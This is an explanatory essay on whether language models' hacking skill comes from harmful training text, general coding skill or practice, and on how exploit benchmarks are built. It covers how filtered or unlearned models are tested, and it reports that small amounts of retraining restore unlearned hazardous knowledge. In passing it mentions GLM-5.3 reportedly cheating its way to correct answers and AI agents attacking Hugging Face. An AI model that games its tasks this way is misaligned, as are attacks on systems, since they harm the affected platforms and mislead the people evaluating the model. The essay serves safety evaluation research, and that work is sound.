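# Where a language model's hacking ability comes from: harmful training text, general data or practice

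## What is being asked, and three possible answers

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and computer code from a very large collection of both. Developers turn the strongest models into agents, which run commands, read the results and keep working at a task for hours. Some agents can now break into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

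One way to ask where such an ability comes from is to compare two models of the same size. The training collection of one includes hacking manuals, lists of known flaws and malicious code. The other has seen only general text and ordinary code. If only the model with the manuals can hack, the ability came from reading about hacking, and a developer could keep it out by keeping the manuals out. If both hack about equally well, the manuals mattered little, and the ability rests on skills that developers want their models to have. It is also possible that neither model hacks well until it has spent some time attempting to. ("Reading" is shorthand here: it means only that a text formed part of the training collection.)

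### Where security material enters

The comparison is hard to run because developers train a model in stages, and security material can enter at every stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean the data, and may remove duplicates or examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training itself, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has broad information but is not specialized for any particular task.

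Some pretraining text is plainly about attack, such as hacking manuals and write-ups of hacking contests. Public vulnerability databases also describe weaknesses, but they exist mainly for defenders. Ordinary code is another source, since every recorded bug fix shows the faulty code beside its correction. With enough of these fixes, the training data contains a great many examples of flaws even without any text on hacking.

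These kinds of text are hard to separate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tests a way of marking hazardous knowledge in training data, divides sentences from a cybersecurity collection into practical ones (hands-on, low-level offensive operations) and conceptual or defensive ones. Its keywords for the practical class include types of malware, but also the names of basic processor instructions for moving, comparing and jumping, which also appear in the low-level code of harmless programs. The method uses the keywords only as a starting point for computing a score for each sentence. Still, the result of removing "the hacking text" depends on where researchers draw the line between it and other text.

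Post-training covers the later stages, in which developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training the model on chosen examples. *RedShell* (2026), for instance, used malicious scripts from several security frameworks to train models that write attack code for penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission. The paper lists a shortage of suitable data as one obstacle.

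In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or, for tasks with checkable results, from an automatic check, which makes the method well suited to mathematics and programming. Much of hacking can be checked this way too. In a "capture the flag" contest, the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and whoever produces the string has solved the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which the model gets a Linux machine with common security tools and, at the harder levels, has to chain at least two steps of exploitation to reach the flag. The same set-up would be a practice environment if reaching the flag earned a reward in training.

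Errors in how a program handles memory are also easy to check, because standard tools detect them without human judgement. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs found by an earlier model, and that all of them were real. They had no comparable check for logic flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, so those are probably harder to practise on.

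A model can also get material indirectly, from another model. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student could in principle learn attack techniques from the teacher's worked solutions, even if its own training data contained no hacking manuals. Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a particular model because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, little is public about how developers make the most advanced ones.

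### Capability and disposition

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and nothing blocks it, while disposition is what it tends to do or refuse to do in a given situation. A test score can reflect both. GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than related models on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it declined to answer, or deliberately limited its answers to, 30% of the questions. Since a refusal is not evidence of inability, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

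Conversely, a model can refuse nothing and still mostly fail. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on 13 simulated attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

The question of where hacking ability comes from is about capability (what a model can do), not disposition (what it tends to do). Training a model to refuse, or undoing that training, changes its disposition but may leave its skill unchanged. "Misaligned" has several meanings but usually refers to disposition, so a model can be misaligned or good at hacking without being both.

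### Finding a flaw, using it and repairing it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate skills and points out that an attack needs both.

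A proof of concept comes between analysing a flaw and exploiting it. It shows that the flaw is real, often by making the program crash. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests that could serve defence or attack, splits each of its 430 tasks into analysis, proof of concept and exploit. One example is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that many web servers run. The proof of concept crashes PHP, while a public exploit for the same flaw gives the attacker a command line on the server. The paper adds that public code collections use the two terms inconsistently, so a report that a model "wrote an exploit" may describe only a crash.

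A zero-day is a vulnerability that is not publicly known when someone finds it. Once it is public, it is called an N-day. By then a repair is usually available but has not yet been installed on many machines. N-days remain dangerous partly because the repair is what Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug", because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong.

That remark points to the overlap between repair and attack. Suppose a program copies an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking the length. To repair the program or attack it, a person has to notice that a long message would spill into neighbouring memory. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. When OpenAI announced a programme of restricted access for security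 professionals, it also noted that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker.

The overlap may also exist inside the model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous technical requests share much of their representation in a model's early and middle layers and separate mainly in the deeper ones. The paper acknowledges that its boundary between the two kinds of request is based on the wording of its prompts, not on a measured distance.

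Knowing how to repair a flaw is only part of what an attacker needs, though. The attacker in the example still has to control what spills over and get past the system's other defences. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that found the 112 Firefox bugs, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. The disagreement is largely about where the rest of a model's hacking ability comes from.

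### The three accounts

On the *content account*, a model can hack because it was trained on material about hacking. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025) takes roughly this view, linking popular models' skill at common attack techniques to the internet text they were trained on. A good argument for the account is that exploitation relies on tricks accumulated over decades, which few competent programmers would reinvent unaided. The account also gives a reason for data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, call filtering promising, more so against complex harmful behaviour such as help with weapons than against simple kinds such as offensive text. They also warn that it is hard to confirm that all the harmful material has been removed from such large datasets, and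 that it remains uncertain how particular data produce new capabilities.

In a broader version of the account, a model's hacking ability also depends on the software it is attacking. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects and the major browsers, and should do worst on industrial control systems or the software inside medical devices. The essay offers no measurements to support this. If it is right, training content matters a great deal, but that content is ordinary code, which a filter for hacking manuals would not remove.

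According to the *general-skill account*, hacking ability comes from skill in code, reasoning and long tasks. Someone who understands exactly what a program does also understands what it will do with an input its author never expected. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's abilities this way and says it did not explicitly train the model to have them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) similarly says that general improvements in its models carry over into jumps in cybersecurity. On capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, in November. This rise is compatible with the general-skill account, but successive models can differ in their security training as well as in their coding, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

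Hacking ability involves more than skill with code. In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) argues that persistence, computer use and coordination with other agents were the abilities behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers had deliberately trained and advertised all three for ordinary agent work.

According to the *practice account*, hacking ability comes mainly from post-training on hacking tasks. A real intrusion consists largely of deciding what to try after something has failed, and manuals seldom record the failed attempts that came before a success. People learn hacking in a similar way, and *Autonomous Penetration Testing* values hacking contests for the hands-on practice they give. Some developers train models for security directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls that model the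 first OpenAI has "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The account is weakest where hacking overlaps with general skill. A model that has practised debugging has already practised reading faulty code, forming a guess and testing it, so it is unclear how much a hacking task adds.

A mixture of the three accounts is more plausible than any one of them alone. Reading may teach a model the names and tricks, general skill may let it apply them to unfamiliar code, and practice may make it reliable over many steps. Considering each account separately is still useful because each leads to different predictions about what happens when a developer changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. The table gives those predictions for capability and leaves out refusals.

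| Change | Content account | General-skill account | Practice account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Developers remove hacking text | Large fall in hacking ability | Small fall, mostly in facts and terminology | Small fall, provided practice continues |
| (b) Developers add hacking text | Clear rise, even at the same level of coding skill | Better recall, little gain on unfamiliar software | Better answers about hacking, little gain in completing attacks |
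| (c) Developers withhold practice on hacking tasks | Little change | Little change, provided general coding practice continues | Large fall, above all on attacks with many steps |
| (d) General coding skill rises | Little change without new hacking text | Hacking ability rises with it | Modest rise until hacking practice follows |

Rows (a) and (b) may give different answers, because a model already trained on thousands of manuals may gain nothing from another thousand, even if it could not hack without any. The result of row (a) also depends on the filter. A filter broad enough to catch bug fixes and low-level code will damage general skill, and the resulting fall in hacking ability will wrongly look like support for the content account. Row (d) is the hardest to arrange, since better coding models usually come from more code and more practice, and some of both will concern security.

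Mixtures cause a further problem. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks after both reading hacking text and practising, 15 after only one of the two, and 5 after neither. Removing either one lowers the score by 45 tasks. The two losses add up to 90, although reading and practice together added only 55. In a case like this, we can say how much the model would lose without the hacking text, but there is no single answer to what share of its ability came from that text.

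### Two meanings of "trained on"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "trained on hacking", which has two meanings. It may mean that the model's training data contained texts about hacking, which the model learned to predict, or that the model attempted hacking tasks and received rewards for success. Two people can therefore both be right about the same model when one says it was trained on hacking, because its pretraining data included contest write-ups, and the other says it was not, because nobody ever gave it a system to break into.

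In its sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says it trained the model to identify vulnerabilities, but not whether the training used worked examples, rewarded attempts or both. The sentence also doesn't mention exploits, and identifying vulnerabilities is the part of hacking that defenders need too.

The ambiguity matters for anyone who wants to limit the ability. Filtering the training data does nothing about a practice environment that the developer adds months later, and withholding practice leaves hacking manuals in the training data. Worked solutions fall between text and practice. When developers fine-tune a model on the transcript of a successful attack, the model reads a record of someone else's practice, possibly another model's.

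## How to measure hacking skill without counting memorised answers

A model can pass a hacking test by working out an attack on the software in front of it or by repeating a published attack. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains the answers to a test. For example, when Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of publicly known flaws in Linux, in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs of the attack.

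A test's scores cannot show where a model's hacking skill came from unless the test separates skill from recall. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 known flaws, 20 of them by repeating write-ups. Its developer trains a second model without any text on hacking, which solves 30. The two models may be equally good at attacking software that nobody has written about, even though the 40% fall looks like strong evidence that the skill comes from text on hacking. Practice can also seem more effective than it is if a developer lets a model practise on the same flaws that later appear in the test.

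### From quiz questions to crashes

Quizzes are the easiest tests to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers often use it to score models after filtering or unlearning. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous information so that the test can be public. *ICCU* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%.

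A quiz mostly measures recall. A model that scores well knows facts and terms but may not be able to break into anything. Some of the cyber questions also miss their target. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of them and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge at all. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on the test. If it forgot everything dangerous but still got 58% of the 20 harmless questions right and guessed on the other 108, its score would be (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%.

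Researchers use WMDP together with a collection of texts that supposedly contains the knowledge its questions test. *SHRED* (2026) found that at least one long keyword from the correct answer appeared in that collection for only 46.1% of the cyber questions, compared with 92.9% of the biology questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model that never saw the collection could therefore have learned many of the answers elsewhere.

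Hacking contests require the model to act. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks, but adds that even these test specific skills in isolation. Contest puzzles are usually small, their designers know they can be solved, and contestants often publish their solutions. Epoch AI describes Cybench, a popular set, as 40 tasks chosen partly because they were recent in 2024. Models trained on later data may have read the solutions.

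*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on real software, which is harder. Given a description of a past vulnerability and the code from before the repair, the agent must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The 1,507 flaws make this a broad test of whether a model can navigate a large program, but causing a crash is only an early part of an attack. The flaws are also public, so a model may remember them. Agents sometimes trigger a different flaw from the one described, and Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make clear that only the described one counts. Epoch AI also found about 5% of the descriptions too vague, so even a perfect model would probably score below 100%.

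### Exploits and simulated networks

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets after it has reached a flaw. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, the repair and a short description of the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. The benchmark checks 16 capabilities in five tiers, with Tier 1 the highest.

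| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It can make the program run the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw, for instance with a crash | 3 |
| 3 | It can manipulate memory inside the engine's sandbox, a walled-off area | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate, read and change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choice | 2 |

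Tier 5 takes almost no effort, because the repair shows where the flaw is. Some repairs also include a test that triggers the flaw, which helps with the next tier.

A program grades every submission. It picks secret values at random, runs the submission three times with different memory layouts, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed, so a memory address copied from a write-up will fail. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. But a memorised exploit that works out its addresses on each run could still pass, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. They saw agents using general techniques from their training data, much as a human researcher would. The instructions also state that the model has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore whatever it thinks it knows, which may discourage recall but cannot eliminate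 it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more software. It has 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw, but by default it does not see the repair. It has to run code that it has no permission to run and use it to fetch a flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them in attacks judged to have used the intended flaw.

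The judge is also supposed to reject copies of public exploits. Wang and colleagues checked its accuracy against human experts on 58 attacks, but they asked only whether each attack used the intended flaw, so we don't know how well the judge recognises copies.

Many of the 898 flaws have no complete public exploit, which limits contamination but means that some of the tasks may be impossible. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's makers privately estimated that 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution in the default setting. At the midpoint of 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes make up 27% of the solvable tasks and 17% of the whole set.

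Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test requires the model to find a flaw itself, whereas both benchmarks give the model one. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that searches open-source projects for bugs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand of these projects and graded the most severe crash it produced. Their five tiers run from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program's execution at tier 5, the reverse of ExploitBench, where tier 1 is the best result. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. A low score is hard to interpret because the test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because Anthropic has not released it.

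A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can keep an attack going across many machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over a company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI built the range itself, so a model is less likely to have memorised a walkthrough than it would be for a public contest. But the range has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

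A failure on a range can also mislead. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

### Flaws that nobody had written about

One way to exclude recall is to test whether a model can find zero-days, which are flaws nobody knew about. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a flaw cannot have appeared in the training data as a known flaw, so the model's discovery must be genuine. One of their examples had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The faulty code was public all that time and may well have been in the training data, but presumably no text there pointed out the fault.

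I would accept that argument for most of these flaws, with a small reservation.

"Previously unknown" means the finders know of no earlier report. A forgotten bug report, or a fix for the same mistake in a related program, could still have helped the model find the bug.

Zero-days are less useful for measuring how good a model is, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and a longer search would probably have found more. Similarly, Epoch AI says that the jump in reported vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview may partly reflect more spending on the search. Outsiders could not check most of the findings, since over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which can later prove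 that Anthropic had those files at the time but don't show what the files contain.

The alternative is to use flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, which give a fixed set of tasks with known answers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) does this with SCONE-bench, a test on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money. The updated version has 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model tested. The model has to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million.

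Twelve tasks is a small sample. A model that could exploit only 78% of such contracts would still exploit all 12 in a random sample about one time in twenty. The dollar total also depends on how much money the contracts happened to hold.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the cutoff of every model tested. The models had no internet access and no source code, only the compiled programs before and after the repair, some analysis of the differences and Microsoft's public notice. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws and gained full control with eight. Since the models saw the repair, the test measures exploitation and gives little evidence of whether they can find flaws unaided.

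Both tests rely on the developer's stated cutoff, which has to hold for post-training as well as pretraining.

### An unpublished attack on a known flaw

Even a known flaw can provide evidence against recall if the model attacks it in a way that nobody has published. Cheng and colleagues describe such a case from ExploitBench, involving the V8 flaw CVE-2023-6702. The public exploits for it worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's first author, wrote that he had privately discussed exactly this approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and that they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, no information on the technique was public.

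This is good evidence that the model did not copy the exploit, because Lee knows the field well and had considered the same idea. But it is a single case that people noticed because it was striking, and Lee could not inspect Anthropic's training data.

His co-author David Brumley gives another example in a post for Bugcrowd, a security company. Mythos Preview did well on CVE-2024-0519, which has no public exploit, and Brumley concludes that the model does more than memorise. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest here, since it builds practice environments for AI developers out of real vulnerabilities and exploits. Such environments also weaken his inference, because a model could have practised on a flaw in private even if nobody ever published an exploit for it. Nothing in these sources indicates that Mythos Preview did, but a search of public write-ups would not reveal it. The ExploitBench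 results page includes a request for developers to disclose any earlier exposure to the benchmark's targets or transcripts.

### New flaws and old methods

A model can't recall a new flaw from its training text, but it may still have learned how to attack that kind of flaw from a manual. For example, if someone wrote the previous section's program, which copies a message without checking its length, last week, the model cannot have read about its flaw. But it may have read hundreds of accounts of the same mistake in other programs, including how attackers used it.

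The evidence suggests that models rely on known methods. Wang and colleagues report that agents escaped V8's sandbox with techniques that security researchers had already described in public. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also used well-understood techniques, although the flaws and the ways it combined the techniques were new. They add that most human hackers don't invent techniques either.

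Success on new flaws therefore fits all three accounts. A completely new technique would be harder to explain under the content account, but experts would have to establish that nothing like it had appeared before. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change the training and test the resulting models on flaws that none of them could have memorised.

### Refusals, tools and budgets

Such a comparison must also test every model under the same conditions, because conditions can change a score as much as training does. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the developers' safety filters off, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks. With OpenAI's default filters on, as they are for ordinary customers, it succeeded on none. The filters stopped it before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, so the score of zero doesn't measure the model's capability.

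Turning off the filters does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. A total score counts all of these as failures, just like attempts in which the model tried every approach it could find without success.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Lee and Brumley tested the effect of automatic reminders, for example to keep going or to submit partial work. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, and more of its runs ended in technical failures. When GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own programming tool, it reached Tier 3 on 20 flaws, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10.

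Budgets limit how long a model can keep trying. Developers measure them in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Xiao and colleagues allowed three million per attempt in a test on the Firefox browser. ExploitGym sets a two-hour limit instead, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks. Lee and Brumley count turns because a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly.

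The number of attempts also has a large effect. A model that has a 25% chance of success on each independent try has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

### Checklist for a reported result

- What did the model have to do? Answering questions, crashing a program, building an exploit and taking over a network are different achievements, and headlines may call any of them "hacking".
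- Did the flaws become public before or after the model's cutoff, and could the model search the web during the test? If it could have read the answer, the score may include recall.
- Has the developer said whether it trained the model on the benchmark's tasks, or on practice environments built from the same flaws?
- Which version of the model did the testers use? Epoch AI points out that some published scores for Mythos Preview come from an early version and others from the stronger one released in April. It also cites a later AISI result in which the April version completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts.
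- How many attempts does the score combine? On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice on 18 flaws without reminders. Cheng and colleagues give 21, because they add the runs with reminders.
- Were the target's normal defences on? When Wang and colleagues switched them on and reran the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview had solved, it succeeded on 45.
- What is the highest score that a perfect model could get, and how did the testers count refusals and blocked attempts?
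- Who ran the test? Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and that the benchmark's authors verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the experiments themselves.

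## Removing harmful text before training and measuring what is lost

On the content account, a model's hacking ability comes from training text about hacking, so a model trained without that text should hack badly. Researchers have tested similar predictions for biology, weapons and medicine, and each time the filtered model had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove, because ordinary code and documentation contain much of what an attacker needs to know.

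### How the experiment works

Researchers first have to define what the model should not learn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that knew biology but no medicine. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show a dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose biology related to biological weapons. They took the boundary from WMDP, a multiple-choice collection that researchers also use for cybersecurity, and targeted whatever knowledge its biology questions test.

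The next step is to find the text, and the method that takes the least computation is a blocklist, a list of words that mark a document as suspect. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up such a list from 24,453 documents on the target subject, then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the documents passed without a closer look. Word lists can also flag harmless documents, since a word like "pathogen" appears in advice on washing salad. For finer decisions, researchers train a classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be about the target subject. They then remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

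A classifier can miss harmful documents and flag harmless ones. If 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them misses 500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, the researchers throw away 9,900 of those, more than the 9,500 harmful ones they remove. A lower threshold would catch some of the remaining 500 but remove more harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final part.

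It is also hard to know in advance how well a classifier will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. They lacked labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and compared several classifiers on those. The best classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they tried it in a two-step filter with one that needed less. The lighter classifier worked well alone, but models trained with the combination did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because real documents differ too much from the invented ones.

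Once the filter is ready, the researchers train one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. Both models have the same design and are trained on the same amount of text, because a model trained on less text will do worse at many things. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on 550 billion tokens of text each. They repeated some documents in the filtered data to reach that total. Chen and colleagues instead drew their filtered data from a larger initial pool.

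Finally, the researchers test both models on the removed subject, on neighbouring subjects and on general ability. Scores on the neighbouring subjects show how precise the filter was. O'Brien and colleagues used school and university biology questions for this. If those scores had also collapsed, the filter would have removed much more than knowledge about weapons, and nobody could have said which missing documents caused the fall.

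### How much the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, far more than blind guessing would. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. The first dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together.

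On the first version, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered model, but better than models treated with the best available unlearning method. On the second, the filtered models scored no better than chance. General ability did not fall measurably, even though the filter removed more than 8% of the documents.

The content account looks right for this kind of knowledge. Many of the questions ask for a particular fact, such as the outcome of one experiment, which a model can hardly work out without having read about it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works here because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, whereas filters for toxic text, which are meant to change how a model behaves, have had mixed results.

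Chen and colleagues report a 33% fall in accuracy relative to chance. This measures how much of the model's lead over guessing was lost, so it is larger than the percentage fall in the raw score. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, so that a model that guesses gets about 25 right. If the unfiltered model gets 45 right and the filtered model gets 35, the raw score falls by 10 points, or 22%. The lead over guessing falls from 20 points to 10, or 50%.

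The actual scores were 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. The lead over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The number of correct answers fell by much less, from about 337 to 308 per 1,000 questions. If each model either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the first would know about 12 answers in 100 and the second about 8. Because the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, small measurement errors have a large effect on the relative fall. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and within those margins the relative fall ranges from 25% to 41%.

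At the chosen threshold, filtering caused no significant drop in scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. The code result is only weak evidence about hacking, because the filter was designed to remove text about weapons, not programs.

Both of these experiments removed whole documents. But a news story about a war may contain one paragraph on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual medical tokens. In the milder version, the tokens stay in the model's input, but training does not reward the model for predicting them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of ability in medicine, models with 521 million parameters lost less ability in biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

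Rathi and Radford found a 7,000-fold loss of compute efficiency for the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering produced a loss of only about 30-fold. They measured how badly each filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how little training an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

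| Training compute of the unfiltered model | Error in predicting medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.0 |
| 10 units | 3.5 |
| 100 units | 3.0 |
| 1,000 units | 2.5 |

Suppose an unfiltered model trained with 1,000 units of compute has an error of 2.5, and a filtered model trained with the same compute has an error of 3.5. If the unfiltered model needs only 10 units to reach 3.5, filtering has caused a 100-fold loss of compute efficiency. Error falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in error can correspond to a much larger difference in compute.

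The 7,000-fold figure therefore does not mean that the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine, or that someone would need 7,000 times the compute to teach it. The figure probably also involves some extrapolation, because an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and they increased the training text roughly in proportion to model size, so the largest took about 900 times the compute of the smallest.

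Prediction error also favours Rathi and Radford's method, because the filter works directly on the tokens the model has to predict. They acknowledge this and ran other tests on the largest models. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. On open-ended answers to common health questions, they were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, one answered that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

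### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. To find out which, researchers train the model further on the harmful subject and measure how quickly its score rises. A model that already has the knowledge should recover after a little training, while one that never had it must learn the subject from the beginning.

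O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 300 million tokens of text on the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps, each adjusting the model once. The filtered models were still resistant at the end, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the best existing post-training safeguards. The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good text, since the makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its texts and questions.

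The safeguards in that comparison were forms of unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Unlearning takes far less compute than filtering because it doesn't require a new pretraining run. In circuit breaking, for example, researchers train the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. RMU, another method, pushes the processing of the chosen text towards a random pattern. Immediately after unlearning, a model can show even less of the chosen knowledge than a filtered one.

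However, models trained to suppress dangerous knowledge often still have it. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The models cannot have learned much about biological weapons from those articles, so they must have had the knowledge all along. The same retraining did not raise the scores of the models trained on filtered data. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

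Filtering has a smaller advantage in Rathi and Radford's tests, at least when it removes whole documents. They retrained their largest models on medical text until each caught up with the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the token-filtered models needed 3 or 13 times as many, depending on the version. In both studies, knowledge is harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning, but how much harder depends on the filter, the subject and the unlearning method.

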